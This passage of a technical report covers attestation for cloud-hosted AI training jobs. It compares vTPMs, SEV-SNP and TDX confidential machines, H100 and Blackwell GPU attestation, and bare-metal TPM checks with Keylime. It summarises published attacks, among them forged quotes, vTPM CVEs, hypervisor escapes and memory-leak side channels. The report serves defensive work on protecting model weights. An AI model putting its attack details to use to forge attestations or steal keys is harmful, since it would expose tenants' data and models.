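Forgery also matters when someone other than the tenant relies on the quote. The owner of a licensed dataset may use a quote to confirm that the tenant is running the agreed software. An insider at the tenant, with help from an insider at the operator, could satisfy the owner with a false quote. An attacker who could read the host's memory for only an hour might also copy the attestation key and keep it for months after losing access, and the key would remain useful until somebody revoked it.

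An operator that signs a false attestation quote gives the tenant evidence that could later embarrass the operator in court. AWS's contractual promise that its staff cannot reach customer content would make a legal claim easier to bring. Large clouds sell to banks and governments, so a proven forgery would probably cost them far more than one stolen model is worth.

A tenant will have difficulty proving that a quote was forged. A good forgery contains exactly the values the tenant expected, so the tenant needs other evidence that the machine ran different software. The tenant also can't tell from the quote whether the operator lied or a thief copied the operator's key. A TPM 2.0 quote also includes a clock reading and a count of restarts. A verifier that stores these might catch a careless attacker, because they can jump backwards after somebody restores old vTPM state. Storing them takes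 little effort, so tenants with their own verifier may as well do it.

The threat of exposure should deter a company that has a reputation to lose. It does much less to deter an outsider who expects to stay anonymous or a state that can forbid the operator to speak.

The remaining argument for vTPMs is that most intrusions start in the guest, where vTPMs help. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) offer some support for this. Between March 14 and May 14, 2026, Google published bulletins on 15 Linux kernel flaws that could let an attacker gain higher privileges on a machine. One of them, Copy Fail, had been in the kernel since 2017 and let any ordinary user become root. The bulletins from January to mid-August describe only two flaws that could let a guest on Compute Engine escape through KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

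These counts are of flaws, not break-ins, and an attacker usually needs a foothold already to exploit a kernel flaw. But they fit the providers' view. They also show a limit of attestation in the guest. Google patches its hypervisor without involving tenants, but tenants have to update their own kernels. A training job that ran from mid-March to mid-May could have stayed on its original kernel through all 15 disclosures. Every quote would have been valid and correctly shown that the vulnerable kernel was the approved one.

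Some attacks target neither the guest nor the hypervisor. In July 2026, Google Cloud disclosed a critical flaw in code repositories for its data and notebook services BigQuery, Dataform and Colab Enterprise. The flaw could have let one customer take over another's repository. If a training job fetched its code from such a repository after booting, the boot registers would not show that an attacker had changed the code.

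The third reply is a good reason to use vTPMs, but it addresses how often attacks happen, not how bad they are. One hijacked hypervisor could expose every guest on the server while their attestation quotes all looked normal. Attackers who want a very valuable model may also be more capable than the average intruder, so figures for ordinary intrusions could be a poor guide.

### Flaws in the vTPM itself

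An attacker in a guest could reach the operator's side through the vTPM, which has to process commands that the guest sends. Many vTPMs and TPM chips, including Google's vTPM, use code derived from the reference implementation that the Trusted Computing Group publishes with the TPM standard. One mistake in that code can therefore affect many products.

In early 2023 the French security company Quarkslab disclosed two such mistakes. With CVE-2023-1017, a malformed command could write two bytes past the end of a buffer, and with CVE-2023-1018, it could read two bytes past the end. That October, Microsoft patched a flaw in its own vTPM, CVE-2023-36718, that could have let an attacker break out of a guest. Moving the vTPM into the guest's own memory, as Microsoft has done with Trusted Launch, limits the damage from such flaws.

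The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library Out-of-Bound Read Vulnerability* (2025) describes another flaw in the reference code, which mishandled inconsistent parameters. A guest could have exploited it to read data it should not see or to stop the TPM from working. The group rated the flaw's severity 6.6 out of 10.

The flaws published on August 11, 2026 are more serious for attestation. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two, both reported by researchers at Intel:

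- CVE-2026-6726 can let a privileged user obtain a certificate for a false TPM key. That user could then sign attestations that appear to come from a genuine TPM.
- CVE-2026-6727 involves small differences in how long the TPM takes to decrypt data. An attacker who measures them may be able to decrypt secrets meant for the TPM, and under some conditions also forge attestations.

An intruder with administrator rights in the guest has the access to vTPM commands needed to exploit either flaw, even if the hypervisor is not hostile. On an affected vTPM, a quote is therefore weaker evidence in the cases covered by the table's first two rows, where it is otherwise most useful.

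The danger depends on how the verifier gets the attestation key. CVE-2026-6726 affects verifiers that accept a new key after an exchange with the TPM, such as the exchange AWS documents for NitroTPM's endorsement key. A verifier that fetches the signing key directly from Google's API does not use such an exchange and may be less exposed.

It is unclear which clouds were vulnerable. CERT Coordination Center notified the first vendors in April 2026, and as of August 12 it listed the status of Google, Microsoft and AWS as unknown. AMD and Intel were affected. Google Cloud rated CVE-2026-6726 as high severity, found it in every published revision of the reference code, and promised to update its systems during planned maintenance. The open-source library libtpms was not vulnerable because its developers had already fixed the same problem under a 2021 identifier. Tenants who verify quotes should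 ask their operator whether the vTPM has the fix and, if it was vulnerable, replace any attestation keys they accepted before the update.

### Escapes and leaks between virtual machines

The hypervisor is the other route for an attack. Narayanan and colleagues counted 428 vulnerabilities in Xen, 111 in KVM and 154 in VMware over about a decade, and these three hypervisors run much of the world's cloud computing. The totals give only a rough idea of the risk, because many of the flaws just crash a machine. Demonstrated attacks are better evidence, and researchers have published several since 2025.

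In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues tested an attack called L1TF Reloaded on the large clouds themselves. It combines a processor flaw from 2018 with a small weakness in the hypervisor. Processors run some instructions ahead of time and discard any unnecessary results, but traces of secret data can remain. Cloud providers had added partial defences years earlier and considered the problem solved.

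The researchers rented ordinary virtual machines, with permission from Google and AWS, and attacked only their own machines. On Google's older N1 machines, they needed 15 hours on average to steal the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. On AWS's C5 machines, the same method leaked only harmless data from the host, because the AWS hypervisor keeps guests' sensitive memory out of its own reach. The AWS result is good independent evidence for part of AWS's design. Google paid a bounty of more than $150,000, the largest its cloud programme had awarded, and both companies had deployed a fix by the time the researchers published their results.

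Hertogh and colleagues' attack could read any part of the host's physical memory, where Google's vTPM keeps its keys in plain text. They didn't target a vTPM, but their attack could probably have read attestation keys on the affected machines. An attacker could then have forged quotes with only read access to memory.

SecurityWeek's *VMScape* covers a related attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025. On AMD's Zen 4 processors, a guest could leak host memory at 32 bytes per second, and extracting a disk-encryption key took 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes). The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations as affected, and describes the flaw as particularly relevant to hypervisors like QEMU, an open-source program that many smaller clouds use to run virtual machines.

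Slow leaks like these threaten a training tenant's keys much more than its model weights. At 32 bytes per second, copying a 100-gigabyte model would take about 99 years, but copying a 32-byte key would take one second once the attacker had found it. A tenant who encrypts checkpoints should therefore keep the key in memory for as short a time as possible.

In 2026 researchers disclosed flaws that could give an attacker control of the host, not just a view of its memory. Nobell's *Januscape* reports that in June Hyunwoo Kim disclosed the first known escape from a guest to the host on KVM for Arm processors. In July Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw that had existed for about 16 years in KVM for Intel and AMD processors. The published demonstration crashes the host, and Kim reports that an unreleased version takes full control of it. Google Cloud announced another possible KVM escape on August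 7.

Google patched both of the later flaws on its running servers without restarting any guests, and says it has seen no exploitation of either. For the August flaw, it advised people who run their own KVM hosts to install the fix as soon as their Linux distributor released it. Operators of smaller GPU clouds may therefore have stayed exposed longer than Google's customers.

AI may also be making these flaws easier to find. *QEMU and UTM Escape* (Ryan A., 2026) describes an escape from QEMU that the security company Calif published in April, as part of a month-long series of bugs it found by pairing frontier AI models with human experts. If such flaws become easier to find, the number of past escapes will understate the future risk, although operators can use the same models to look for them first.

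For a tenant on one of the three large clouds, an intruder in the guest still seems much more likely than a hijacked hypervisor. The providers patch quickly, and none of these disclosures involved a known attack on a customer. But a skilled attacker might have gone unnoticed, since neither Google's nor AWS's monitoring detected the L1TF Reloaded experiments on their production servers.

The risk is also uneven within a training cluster. Most of these attacks require the attacker to rent a virtual machine on the same server as the victim. A large GPU virtual machine often fills its server, so an outsider would need some other way in. The tenant's key server and verifier are more exposed because they usually run on small virtual machines that share a server with other customers. They also hold the keys for the whole cluster, so a dedicated host is worth the small extra cost.

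## Virtual TPMs inside hardware-encrypted virtual machines

A tenant who doesn't want to trust the hypervisor can still use a vTPM if it runs in memory the hypervisor cannot read. The evidence for the vTPM then starts with a signature from AMD or Intel hardware instead of one from the cloud operator. In principle this fixes all three weaknesses of an ordinary vTPM, because the hypervisor can't copy the keys, the processor measures the guest firmware before it runs, and the verifier doesn't need the operator's certificate. The large cloud providers have so far delivered only parts of this.

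### What the processor protects and measures

AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) both encrypt each virtual machine's memory with its own key, which the hypervisor never receives. Encryption alone would not stop a hypervisor from replacing an encrypted page with an older copy, so SEV-SNP also tracks which virtual machine owns each page. Google Cloud also offers confidential VMs with plain SEV, an earlier AMD technology without this protection. Attestation for these SEV machines comes entirely from the hypervisor's vTPM, so a tenant should check which technology a machine uses.

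The hypervisor still decides when the machine runs, and it carries its disk and network traffic. According to the Linux kernel's *Confidential Computing VMs*, which covers Microsoft's hypervisor, this traffic passes through unencrypted memory that the guest shares with the host. The guest copies each incoming message into encrypted memory before checking it, because the host could otherwise change the message after the check.

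While the host loads a confidential VM, the processor hashes the VM's initial memory to produce the launch measurement. Software in the guest can request a signed report containing this hash and 64 bytes of the requester's choice.

The launch measurement usually covers only the guest firmware, because the kernel and everything after it load later from a disk. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, cite a finding that hashing even moderately large parts of a machine at launch makes it boot far too slowly. They also describe an attack on a verifier that checks only the firmware:

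1. A hostile hypervisor starts a real confidential VM with the approved firmware but attaches a disk with a malicious operating system.
2. The malicious system requests a report and puts the hash of the attacker's public key in the 64 free bytes.
3. The verifier finds a valid signature and the right firmware hash, so it opens an encrypted connection to whoever holds that key and sends its secrets.

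The attacker can hold the key on an ordinary computer, where nothing protects the secrets. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the tenant is basically no better off than without attestation.

The tenant therefore needs evidence about the kernel too. One method is to place hashes of the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the command line inside the firmware image before launch, so that the launch measurement covers them. The firmware then won't start a kernel that doesn't match its hash. This requires control over the firmware, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that none of the three large clouds let tenants supply their own. Another method is to put a vTPM inside the encrypted machine to record the rest of the boot.

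### Binding the vTPM to the processor's report

Narayanan and colleagues built such a vTPM for SEV-SNP in 2023. They used a feature that divides a virtual machine into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs). These resemble Microsoft's virtual trust levels, but the processor enforces them and the numbering is reversed, so VMPL0 is the most privileged. The vTPM runs at VMPL0 in a small program called a secure VM service module (SVSM). The guest's firmware and operating system run at VMPL1 and cannot read the vTPM's memory.

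The machine starts like this:

1. The hypervisor loads the SVSM and the guest firmware, and the processor includes both in the launch measurement.
2. The SVSM runs first. Its vTPM creates a new endorsement key, using random numbers from processor instructions that the host cannot influence.
3. The vTPM requests a processor report and puts the hash of its public endorsement key in the free bytes.
4. The processor adds the launch measurement and the privilege level of the requester, then signs the report.
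5. The vTPM stores the report in the place where a TPM normally keeps its endorsement key certificate.
6. The guest boots, and each stage sends its measurements to the vTPM.

The verifier ends up with two linked signatures. Here *L* is the launch measurement, *EK* the public endorsement key and *ak* the private attestation key:

```
Report:  R = Sign(chip key, L || VMPL || H(EK))
Quote:   Q = Sign(ak, PCRs || nonce)
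```

It checks the report first and the quote afterwards:

1. The signature on R leads back to AMD's root certificate.
2. L matches the SVSM and firmware that the tenant expects.
3. The privilege level in R is 0.
4. The hash in R matches the endorsement key that the machine presents.
5. The vTPM decrypts a secret that only a TPM with both *EK* and *ak* could open, the same exchange that AWS documents for NitroTPM.
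6. Q has a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected PCR values.

Each of the middle checks stops a different attack. An intruder with full control of the guest could run a fake vTPM in ordinary software and obtain a genuine report for its key, but the report would show VMPL1 instead of VMPL0. A hostile operator could leave out the SVSM so that the operating system runs at VMPL0 and can request a report with the right level, but the launch measurement would then be wrong. Someone could also present a genuine report from another machine or an earlier boot, but the hash in it would not match the current endorsement key.

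Commands to the vTPM travel through a page of the guest's encrypted memory. The hypervisor has to switch the processor between privilege levels for each command, but can't read or change it. The hypervisor can block a command only by stopping the whole virtual machine.

The random numbers are a weak point because an attacker who could predict them could recreate the vTPM's keys and forge quotes. Narayanan and colleagues cite an AMD bug that made one of the processor's random-number instructions return a constant. They suggest mixing in a secret from the AMD Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the chip.

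### Speed and the cost of forgetting

The prototype added about 1,500 lines of code and ready-made libraries to the existing SVSM. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, needed only a small change to accept the processor's report instead of a certificate. The team ran each of four TPM commands 3,000 times, repeated the experiment three times, and compared the average delays with those of a vTPM on the host and a physical TPM chip.

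| Command | Speed compared with a vTPM on the host | Speed compared with a physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Read the PCRs | 5 times faster | 9,000 times faster |
| Extend a PCR | 1.8 times faster | 3,900 times faster |
| Produce a quote | 5 times faster | 25,000 times faster |
| Create a primary key | 3.5 times faster | 25,000 times faster |

The vTPM on the host was slower because each command had to pass through a connection to a separate process. The physical chip took about a quarter of a second to produce a quote, partly because such chips are usually attached by a slow connection. Speed matters little for a training job, which requests few quotes, but moving the vTPM into encrypted memory evidently doesn't slow it down.

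The main cost is that this vTPM forgets everything when the machine stops. It creates new keys at every boot and keeps no file on the host. That leaves the operator with no stored state to copy or roll back, but a tenant can't seal a disk key in the usual way. Narayanan and colleagues worked around this with an intermediate key:

1. The tenant encrypts the disk key under an intermediate key and stores the result in the initial ramdisk.
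2. At each boot, the vTPM creates a new storage key.
3. The tenant's server verifies the machine, encrypts the intermediate key to the new storage key, and sends it.
4. The vTPM opens the intermediate key and then the disk key.

The machine therefore depends on the tenant's server at every restart. A training team that already runs a key server gives up little.

Narayanan and colleagues assumed the TPM code had no bugs. They used Microsoft's version of the reference implementation, the code family in which Intel's researchers found the flaws disclosed in August 2026. A vTPM moved to VMPL0 still needs patches, because an intruder in the guest can still send it commands.

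### COCONUT-SVSM and OpenHCL

COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source project that develops the same idea for wider use. FOSDEM's *Updates on Coconut SVSM* (2025) describes a service module written in Rust, with a vTPM built from the Trusted Computing Group's C code. The vTPM then still lost its state at every restart, and the developers were planning their first official release, which they labelled a development release.

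Coconut-SVSM's developers want to support ordinary Linux systems that restart, update themselves and unlock their disks without the tenant's help. KVM Forum's *Coconut-SVSM* (2024) presents a plan in which the service module would attest itself to a server before the guest starts, and the server would then send the key that unlocks the vTPM's stored state. KVM Forum's *COCONUT SVSM* (2025) reports progress, as of September 2025, on a vTPM with persistent state and on protected storage for UEFI variables. Protecting those variables would help because they include the Secure Boot lists.

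Two clouds now offer something close to this design. Suzaki (2026), in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample*, tested SEV-SNP machines on AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and the Japanese provider Sakura. On Sakura, the operating system ran at VMPL2, and keys stored in the vTPM disappeared after a restart, as expected of a vTPM without lasting state. Keys on the other three clouds survived, but Suzaki could not establish how well the operators protect them while the machine is off.

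Google has offered COCONUT-SVSM's vTPM as a preview on its SEV-SNP machines since at least June 2026. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, use it to protect the private key with which a server proves its identity over TLS, the encryption protocol behind secure websites. If that key sits in ordinary guest memory, an intruder who can read the memory can copy the key, save the machine's attestation evidence and impersonate the server from elsewhere. Keeping the key at VMPL0 lets the server request signatures without ever holding the key. An intruder can still request signatures while inside the machine, but not after being removed.

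Kolga and Albers write that no cloud provider's attestation service takes part in the check, which is true of the signature, since it leads back to AMD. But the verifier also needs to know which code the launch measurement represents, and a tenant who can't rebuild the service module and firmware from source still depends on Google for that.

Microsoft took a broader approach with its paravisor, the layer that also holds the vTPM in Trusted Launch. On SEV-SNP, the paravisor runs at VMPL0 and the guest at VMPL2. On TDX, the paravisor runs in an outer virtual machine with the guest nested inside it. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, Microsoft's layer handles more than COCONUT does, including interrupts and memory changes. Operating systems therefore need fewer modifications, but the tenant has to trust more code. COCONUT's developers have also been working on the nested arrangement,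 and slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024) report a demonstration that could boot an unmodified Linux kernel on TDX.

Azure's vTPM keeps its state between boots. Narayanan and colleagues report that Microsoft's attestation service checks the machine and issues a token for decrypting this state and the disk. Persistent state is more convenient than a vTPM that loses its state at each reboot, but the tenant relies on a service run by the cloud operator whenever the machine needs that token.

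### Intel's runtime registers

TDX can record the whole boot without a vTPM. Intel's TDX module, a piece of software that runs in a protected processor mode, holds one register for the launch measurement and four runtime measurement registers (RTMRs). The runtime registers follow the same extend rule as PCRs, with SHA-384 as the hash function. Their contents vary somewhat between systems. Suzaki and Eisoldt and colleagues describe roughly this layout:

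| Register | Typical contents |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Guest firmware, fixed at launch |
| RTMR0 | Firmware configuration and hardware tables |
| RTMR1 | Bootloader and kernel |
| RTMR2 | Kernel command line and initial ramdisk |
| RTMR3 | Free for software that starts later |

A hypervisor cannot write to these registers, so Google Cloud classifies its TDX machines as "hardware attested". It calls its SEV-SNP machines a hybrid because the processor measures only their firmware, and the standard vTPM on the hypervisor records the bootloader and kernel. For a tenant who distrusts the operator, TDX therefore gives better evidence about the kernel on Google Cloud, at least until the COCONUT preview becomes a regular product.

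The registers can't hold keys or seal secrets, though. Google's TDX machines still come with the hypervisor's vTPM for software that needs one, but a tenant who seals a disk key to it is trusting the hypervisor again. The tenant can avoid this by fetching the key from an external server that checks the TDX quote before releasing it.

The measurements also depend on the guest firmware to measure the next stage correctly. When Suzaki tested Azure, all four runtime registers held zeros and Azure supplied no event log, so tenants there have to rely on the paravisor's vTPM for evidence about the kernel.

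### How far a tenant can check each cloud

Scopelliti and colleagues sorted attestation into five levels, each of which includes the ones below it.

| Level | What the tenant has verified |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | The machine runs on genuine, up-to-date confidential hardware |
| 2 | It started with the expected firmware |
| 3 | It loaded the expected kernel, initial ramdisk and command line |
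| 4 | It loaded the expected operating system files and applications |

In tests of SEV-SNP machines on March 26, 2024, all three large clouds reached level 4 if the tenant trusted the operator's software and services. Without that trust, AWS reached level 2, Google level 1 and Azure level 0. The researchers call this second score the "trustworthy" level.

AWS scored highest because it publishes its guest firmware. Scopelliti and colleagues built the firmware themselves, and their measurement matched the processor's. AWS could not score higher because its vTPM runs in the hypervisor. Google let the guest request a report directly from the processor, but its firmware was closed-source.

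Azure got zero even though it was the only one of the three with a vTPM inside the encrypted machine. The guest could not request a processor report directly and instead received one that the paravisor had requested at boot. That request included no fresh number from the verifier, so someone could replay an old report. Narayanan's vTPM also reuses a report from boot, but it makes a new endorsement key at each boot, so an old report doesn't match the new key. Azure's attestation key stays the same between boots, so a fresh quote from it shows that the key is still in use but can't by itself show that the stored report describes the current boot.

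In March 2025 Eisoldt and colleagues published a wider comparison, covering SEV-SNP machines on all three clouds, TDX machines on Google Cloud, and Azure's confidential containers. They asked how a tenant can identify the machine, which measurements the tenant can reproduce, and whom the tenant still has to trust. Their main results for virtual machines follow.

| | AWS SEV-SNP | Azure SEV-SNP | Google SEV-SNP | Google TDX |
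|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest firmware | Open source | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Report directly from the hardware | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where the kernel's measurements go | vTPM on the hypervisor | vTPM in a closed paravisor | vTPM, presumably on the host | TDX registers |
| Who must be trusted | AMD and AWS | AMD and Microsoft | AMD and Google | Intel and Google |

None of them let a tenant verify the whole trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Azure's containers had the same problem, because although the tenant could set a policy for which containers may run and the processor's report included the policy's hash, closed Microsoft software enforced the policy.

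Only Google's TDX machines could be told apart by their measurements. On the others, an impostor with the same firmware but a different operating system could present the same launch measurement. Eisoldt and colleagues also found that AWS altered imported disk images with a closed tool, so tenants could not work out reference values for the operating system. AWS's attestable images, introduced later that year, give tenants those values, but the hypervisor still signs the evidence.

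Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for these gaps, including legal duties to disclose data and the difficulty of letting customers supply firmware. They also point out that some customers never meant to exclude the operator. For example, a hospital and an AI company training a model together might worry only about each other and be content to treat the cloud as a neutral party. Current products suit such customers fairly well.

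### What has changed since the comparisons

Google now publishes signed endorsements for its firmware. A tenant takes the launch measurement from the processor's report, downloads the matching endorsement, and checks Google's signature. Scopelliti and colleagues thought an early version of the tool might raise Google to level 2, although their own definition requires source code that the tenant can inspect. The check would reveal firmware replaced by an outsider, or by an employee who could not get a false version signed, but not a backdoor that Google had approved.

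Microsoft published the OpenHCL source code in October 2024, which removed one obstacle on Azure, but Eisoldt and colleagues reported in 2025 that the confidential VMs they studied did not yet use OpenHCL. Even where Azure does use it, a tenant needs a build whose hash matches the processor's launch measurement. Unless the rest of the guest firmware is also open, the tenant still has to trust Microsoft for part of the boot.

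Suzaki's tests in early 2026 largely matched the earlier studies. The processor's report confirmed that the hardware was genuine on every cloud tested, but it did not cover the standard vTPMs on AWS and Google Cloud or show whether Secure Boot was on. The clearest improvement for tenants is therefore Google's COCONUT preview, which could extend the processor's report to cover the vTPM.

Kuznetsov (2025), in *A long way towards zero trust*, warns of a risk after boot from provisioning agents such as cloud-init, which configure a new machine with data from the operator. Existing agents have no good way to authenticate that data, so a hostile operator might use one to add its own login key to a machine that had just passed every check. Kuznetsov prefers images with the access keys already installed and no agent.

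Clusters have a similar gap. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) notes that Azure and Google let tenants use confidential VMs as Kubernetes nodes but don't provide a confidential control plane. Someone who controlled the control plane could place an extra container beside the training job. The paper's prototype for SEV-SNP records such events inside the guest and lets each party choose which evidence to collect. The launch measurement covers the recording software, so a verifier can check it before relying on its records.

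### Joining the GPU's report to the machine's

The processor's report doesn't cover the GPU, which has its own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available GPU with a confidential mode. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the driver encrypts all commands and data that pass between the processor and the GPU, and existing GPU programs run unchanged.

The H100 also signs a report about itself, so the tenant has reports from two makers' chips and must confirm that both concern the same machine. Otherwise, an attacker could show the tenant a genuine report from one GPU while the virtual machine sent its data to another.

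CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how a security company tried this on Google Cloud, with early-access TDX machines and H100s. Intel offers a service that checks both reports together, but it didn't work there at the time, so CENSUS joined them by hand:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the confidential VM.
2. The server creates a certificate and puts its hash, with the nonce, in a TDX quote.
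3. The client checks the quote's signature, the measurement registers, the nonce and the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server uses the same certificate.
5. The server confirms that the GPU is in confidential mode and not in development mode, then obtains an attestation token for it.
6. The client validates the token with NVIDIA's attestation service, compares it with its policy, and uploads the workload.

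The server program links the reports. It chooses the nonce for the GPU, and the client accepts the token because the token came from a machine whose software the client has already checked. A client that checked only the firmware in step 3 would have no evidence that the GPU belonged to that machine.

The same applies to the GPU driver. CENSUS found that the GPU's report covers its firmware and hardware settings but not the guest's driver, which sets up the encrypted session. A malicious driver could undermine that session while the GPU still produced a valid report. The tenant therefore has to include the driver in the virtual machine's measurements, for example by placing it in a read-only image with a root hash in the kernel command line.

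CENSUS's results for the processor were mixed. It packed the kernel, ramdisk and command line into one boot file and could calculate RTMR1 in advance, but it did not calculate RTMR0. It could check the firmware measurement with Google's tool, but it could not read the firmware's source code. It rebuilt the Intel program that signs TDX quotes and got the same hash as Intel's version. It could not do this for the TDX module because Intel offered no reproducible build.

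The tenant still has to trust Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the key that certifies a machine's signing key, so Intel could in principle produce a valid quote with false contents. CENSUS considers this unlikely. But for a tenant worried about state compulsion, a confidential VM adds the chip maker to the companies that a government might approach.

An NVIDIA driver newer than the one specified in the deployment guide crashed the guest's kernel, and CENSUS could not divide the GPU between several workloads. The driver problem would matter more to a training team, which may have to delay driver upgrades that its software needs.

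### Training on several GPUs and several servers

Most large training jobs need many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and the H100's confidential mode handles this badly. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the H100 leaves NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unprotected. Secure traffic between H100s therefore has to go through the host, losing much of the benefit of NVLink. The H100 also doesn't encrypt its own memory. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both NVLink traffic and GPU memory, but in September 2025 no cloud offered the Blackwell B100 in confidential mode.

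At that time only Azure and Google Cloud offered confidential H100s for production use. Microsoft lists one family of confidential GPU machines, the NCCads H100 v5 series, which uses SEV-SNP. Tenants can't resize these machines, and Microsoft lists only one operating system image for them, Ubuntu 22.04.

Most published measurements are of inference, which means running a finished model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), for example, tested two language models on one H100. It cites earlier work that found transfers between the processor and the GPU to be an important source of delay.

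Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured inference and training on B200 GPUs with TDX. They ran the same workloads on one physical server with the protections on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3% throughput, while standard software setups lost 30 to 40%, a loss they attribute to avoidable settings. The protections did not affect the GPU's computing speed, energy use or usable memory.

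They found two separate costs. Each operation that involves the host takes a little longer, and encrypted traffic over NVLink adds a cost that grows with the share of time the GPUs spend exchanging data. A rough formula for one training step would be:

```
extra time = (host operations × extra time per operation)
           + (time spent exchanging data × slowdown from encryption)
```

Larger batches spread the first overhead over more work. The second depends on how the job divides the model across GPUs. In a hypothetical case where the GPUs spend 30% of each step exchanging data and encryption slows that part by 20%, the step takes 6% longer. Training usually combines results from all the GPUs at every step, so the 1 to 3% figure for inference could be too low for a job that communicates heavily. A tenant should measure its own job with the protections on and off before renting machines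 for months.

Asad and Grunseid used a single server, so their figures don't include traffic between servers. Fast training networks normally let a network card read GPU memory directly. A card outside the protected boundary can't do that without exposing the data, so the job has to encrypt the traffic first and usually send it through the host's shared memory. The overhead could be much higher than on one server.

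Every server also needs its own check before it joins the job. With 64 servers of eight GPUs each, the verifier would have to examine 64 processor reports and 512 GPU reports, and match each GPU to its server. If it missed even one untrustworthy server, that server could receive the weights too.

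## Renting the whole server: physical TPMs on bare-metal nodes

A tenant who distrusts the operator's hypervisor can also rent a bare-metal node, which has no hypervisor, and run their own kernel directly on the hardware. The TPM is a chip on the server's board, or sometimes a function inside the processor, and the TPM's maker certifies its keys. Google Cloud's *Bare metal instances* describes direct access to the server's processor and memory with no Google hypervisor in between, and Oracle advertises that it installs no software on its bare-metal machines.

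Operators sell bare-metal servers mainly on speed. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, says on its *Bare Metal Servers* page that virtualisation limits performance and makes a job harder to observe. Some training teams may therefore already rent bare metal without having considered attestation.

With no hypervisor, nobody can copy the TPM's keys out of host memory, and the tenant can check those keys without the operator's certificate. The firmware still takes the first measurement, but this firmware usually comes from the server's manufacturer, and the TPM records hashes of the firmware's actual code. The tenant is also the only one on the server, so leaks between virtual machines don't matter there.

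In exchange, the tenant takes on the risk of firmware tampering. An intruder with administrator rights on a bare-metal node can access the physical devices directly and may be able to rewrite their firmware, which a hypervisor would normally prevent. Every earlier tenant of that server had the same access.

### Checking one server

Suppose a tenant rents an eight-GPU server and wants to send it a dataset key only if it booted the right software. The tenant's verifier would work through these steps:

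1. It reads the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key and follows the chain up to the root certificate of the TPM's maker, such as Infineon, Intel or AMD.
2. It compares the fingerprint of the endorsement key with the one on record for that server.
3. It confirms that one TPM holds both the endorsement key and the new attestation key, through the same encrypted-secret exchange as with NitroTPM.
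4. It sends a nonce and receives a quote and an event log.
5. It compares PCR 0 to PCR 7 with reference values for the server's firmware and settings.
6. It checks the bootloader, kernel and command line against the tenant's own build, then releases the dataset key.

Step 2 is necessary even with a valid maker's certificate, which shows only that the chip is genuine. The same maker has certified millions of other chips, including any that an attacker has bought. SPIRL's *TPM Endorsement Key*, a guide to a commercial identity product, describes two checks, one against a list of trusted makers and the other against a list of fingerprints for known chips. If an administrator configures both, a TPM needs to pass only one. Adding a maker's root certificate to a list of known chips therefore loosens the policy.

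For step 5, NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* gives a useful example from a Dell server. It belongs to the documentation for NCX Infra Controller (NICo), open-source software with which operators manage bare-metal GPU servers. The registers held much more than a vTPM's firmware registers usually do:

| Register | Contents on the Dell server |
|---|---|
| PCR 0 | The earliest firmware code and its version, and several other pieces of UEFI firmware |
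| PCR 1 | Firmware settings, the boot order and individual boot entries |
| PCR 2 | 29 drivers that the firmware loaded before the operating system |
| PCR 3 and PCR 6 | Only a separator |
| PCR 4 | Boot programs, including one of Dell's own and the operating system image |
| PCR 5 | The handover from firmware to the operating system |
| PCR 7 | Secure Boot state and key lists, and the state of DMA protection |
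| PCR 8 and PCR 9 | Name of the boot image, its options and a record of the initial ramdisk |
| PCR 11 | The kernel, command line and ramdisk inside the boot image |

PCR 7 showed that Secure Boot was off and that the firmware had disabled DMA protection. This protection limits direct memory access (DMA), which lets cards read and write the server's memory without involving the processor. A verifier that checked only the signature and the nonce would have accepted this machine.

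If the vendor doesn't publish firmware hashes, the tenant can compare the rented servers with each other. NICo groups its reference values by manufacturer, product and firmware version, and a tenant with 64 supposedly identical nodes can do the same. If 63 nodes have the same PCR 0 value and one differs, the tenant should keep its keys away from that node until the operator explains the difference. PCR 1 and PCR 2 are less suitable because a different boot order or an extra card also changes them. The comparison would miss firmware altered in the same way on every node.

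The record still depends on the code that takes the first measurement, so many servers have hardware that checks this code before it runs. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) adds a second record. According to *Proof of Cloud*, the processor enforces a measured launch of the operating system or hypervisor, and the results go into separate registers, including PCR 17 and PCR 18. An attacker who altered the early firmware would also have to get past these measurements, but the tenant needs a server and a bootloader that support TXT.

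### Keylime as the tenant's verifier

Tenants can use Keylime instead of writing their own verifier. This open-source system, which Narayanan and colleagues adapted for their vTPM, was also designed for physical TPMs. It has an agent that runs on each node, a registrar that stores the nodes' keys, and a verifier that requests quotes. Tenants should run the registrar and verifier on machines outside the cluster, preferably with a different operator or in their own offices.

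A new node would join a training cluster like this:

1. The agent has the TPM create an attestation key, then sends the public keys and the maker's certificate to the registrar.
2. The registrar uses the encrypted-secret exchange to confirm that one TPM holds both keys.
3. The tenant's command-line tool checks the certificate against a folder of makers' root certificates. The tenant can add a script that also looks up the chip's fingerprint.
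4. The tool encrypts a package for the node, for example a file with the dataset key, under a random key K. It splits K into two halves and sends one to the agent and the other to the verifier.
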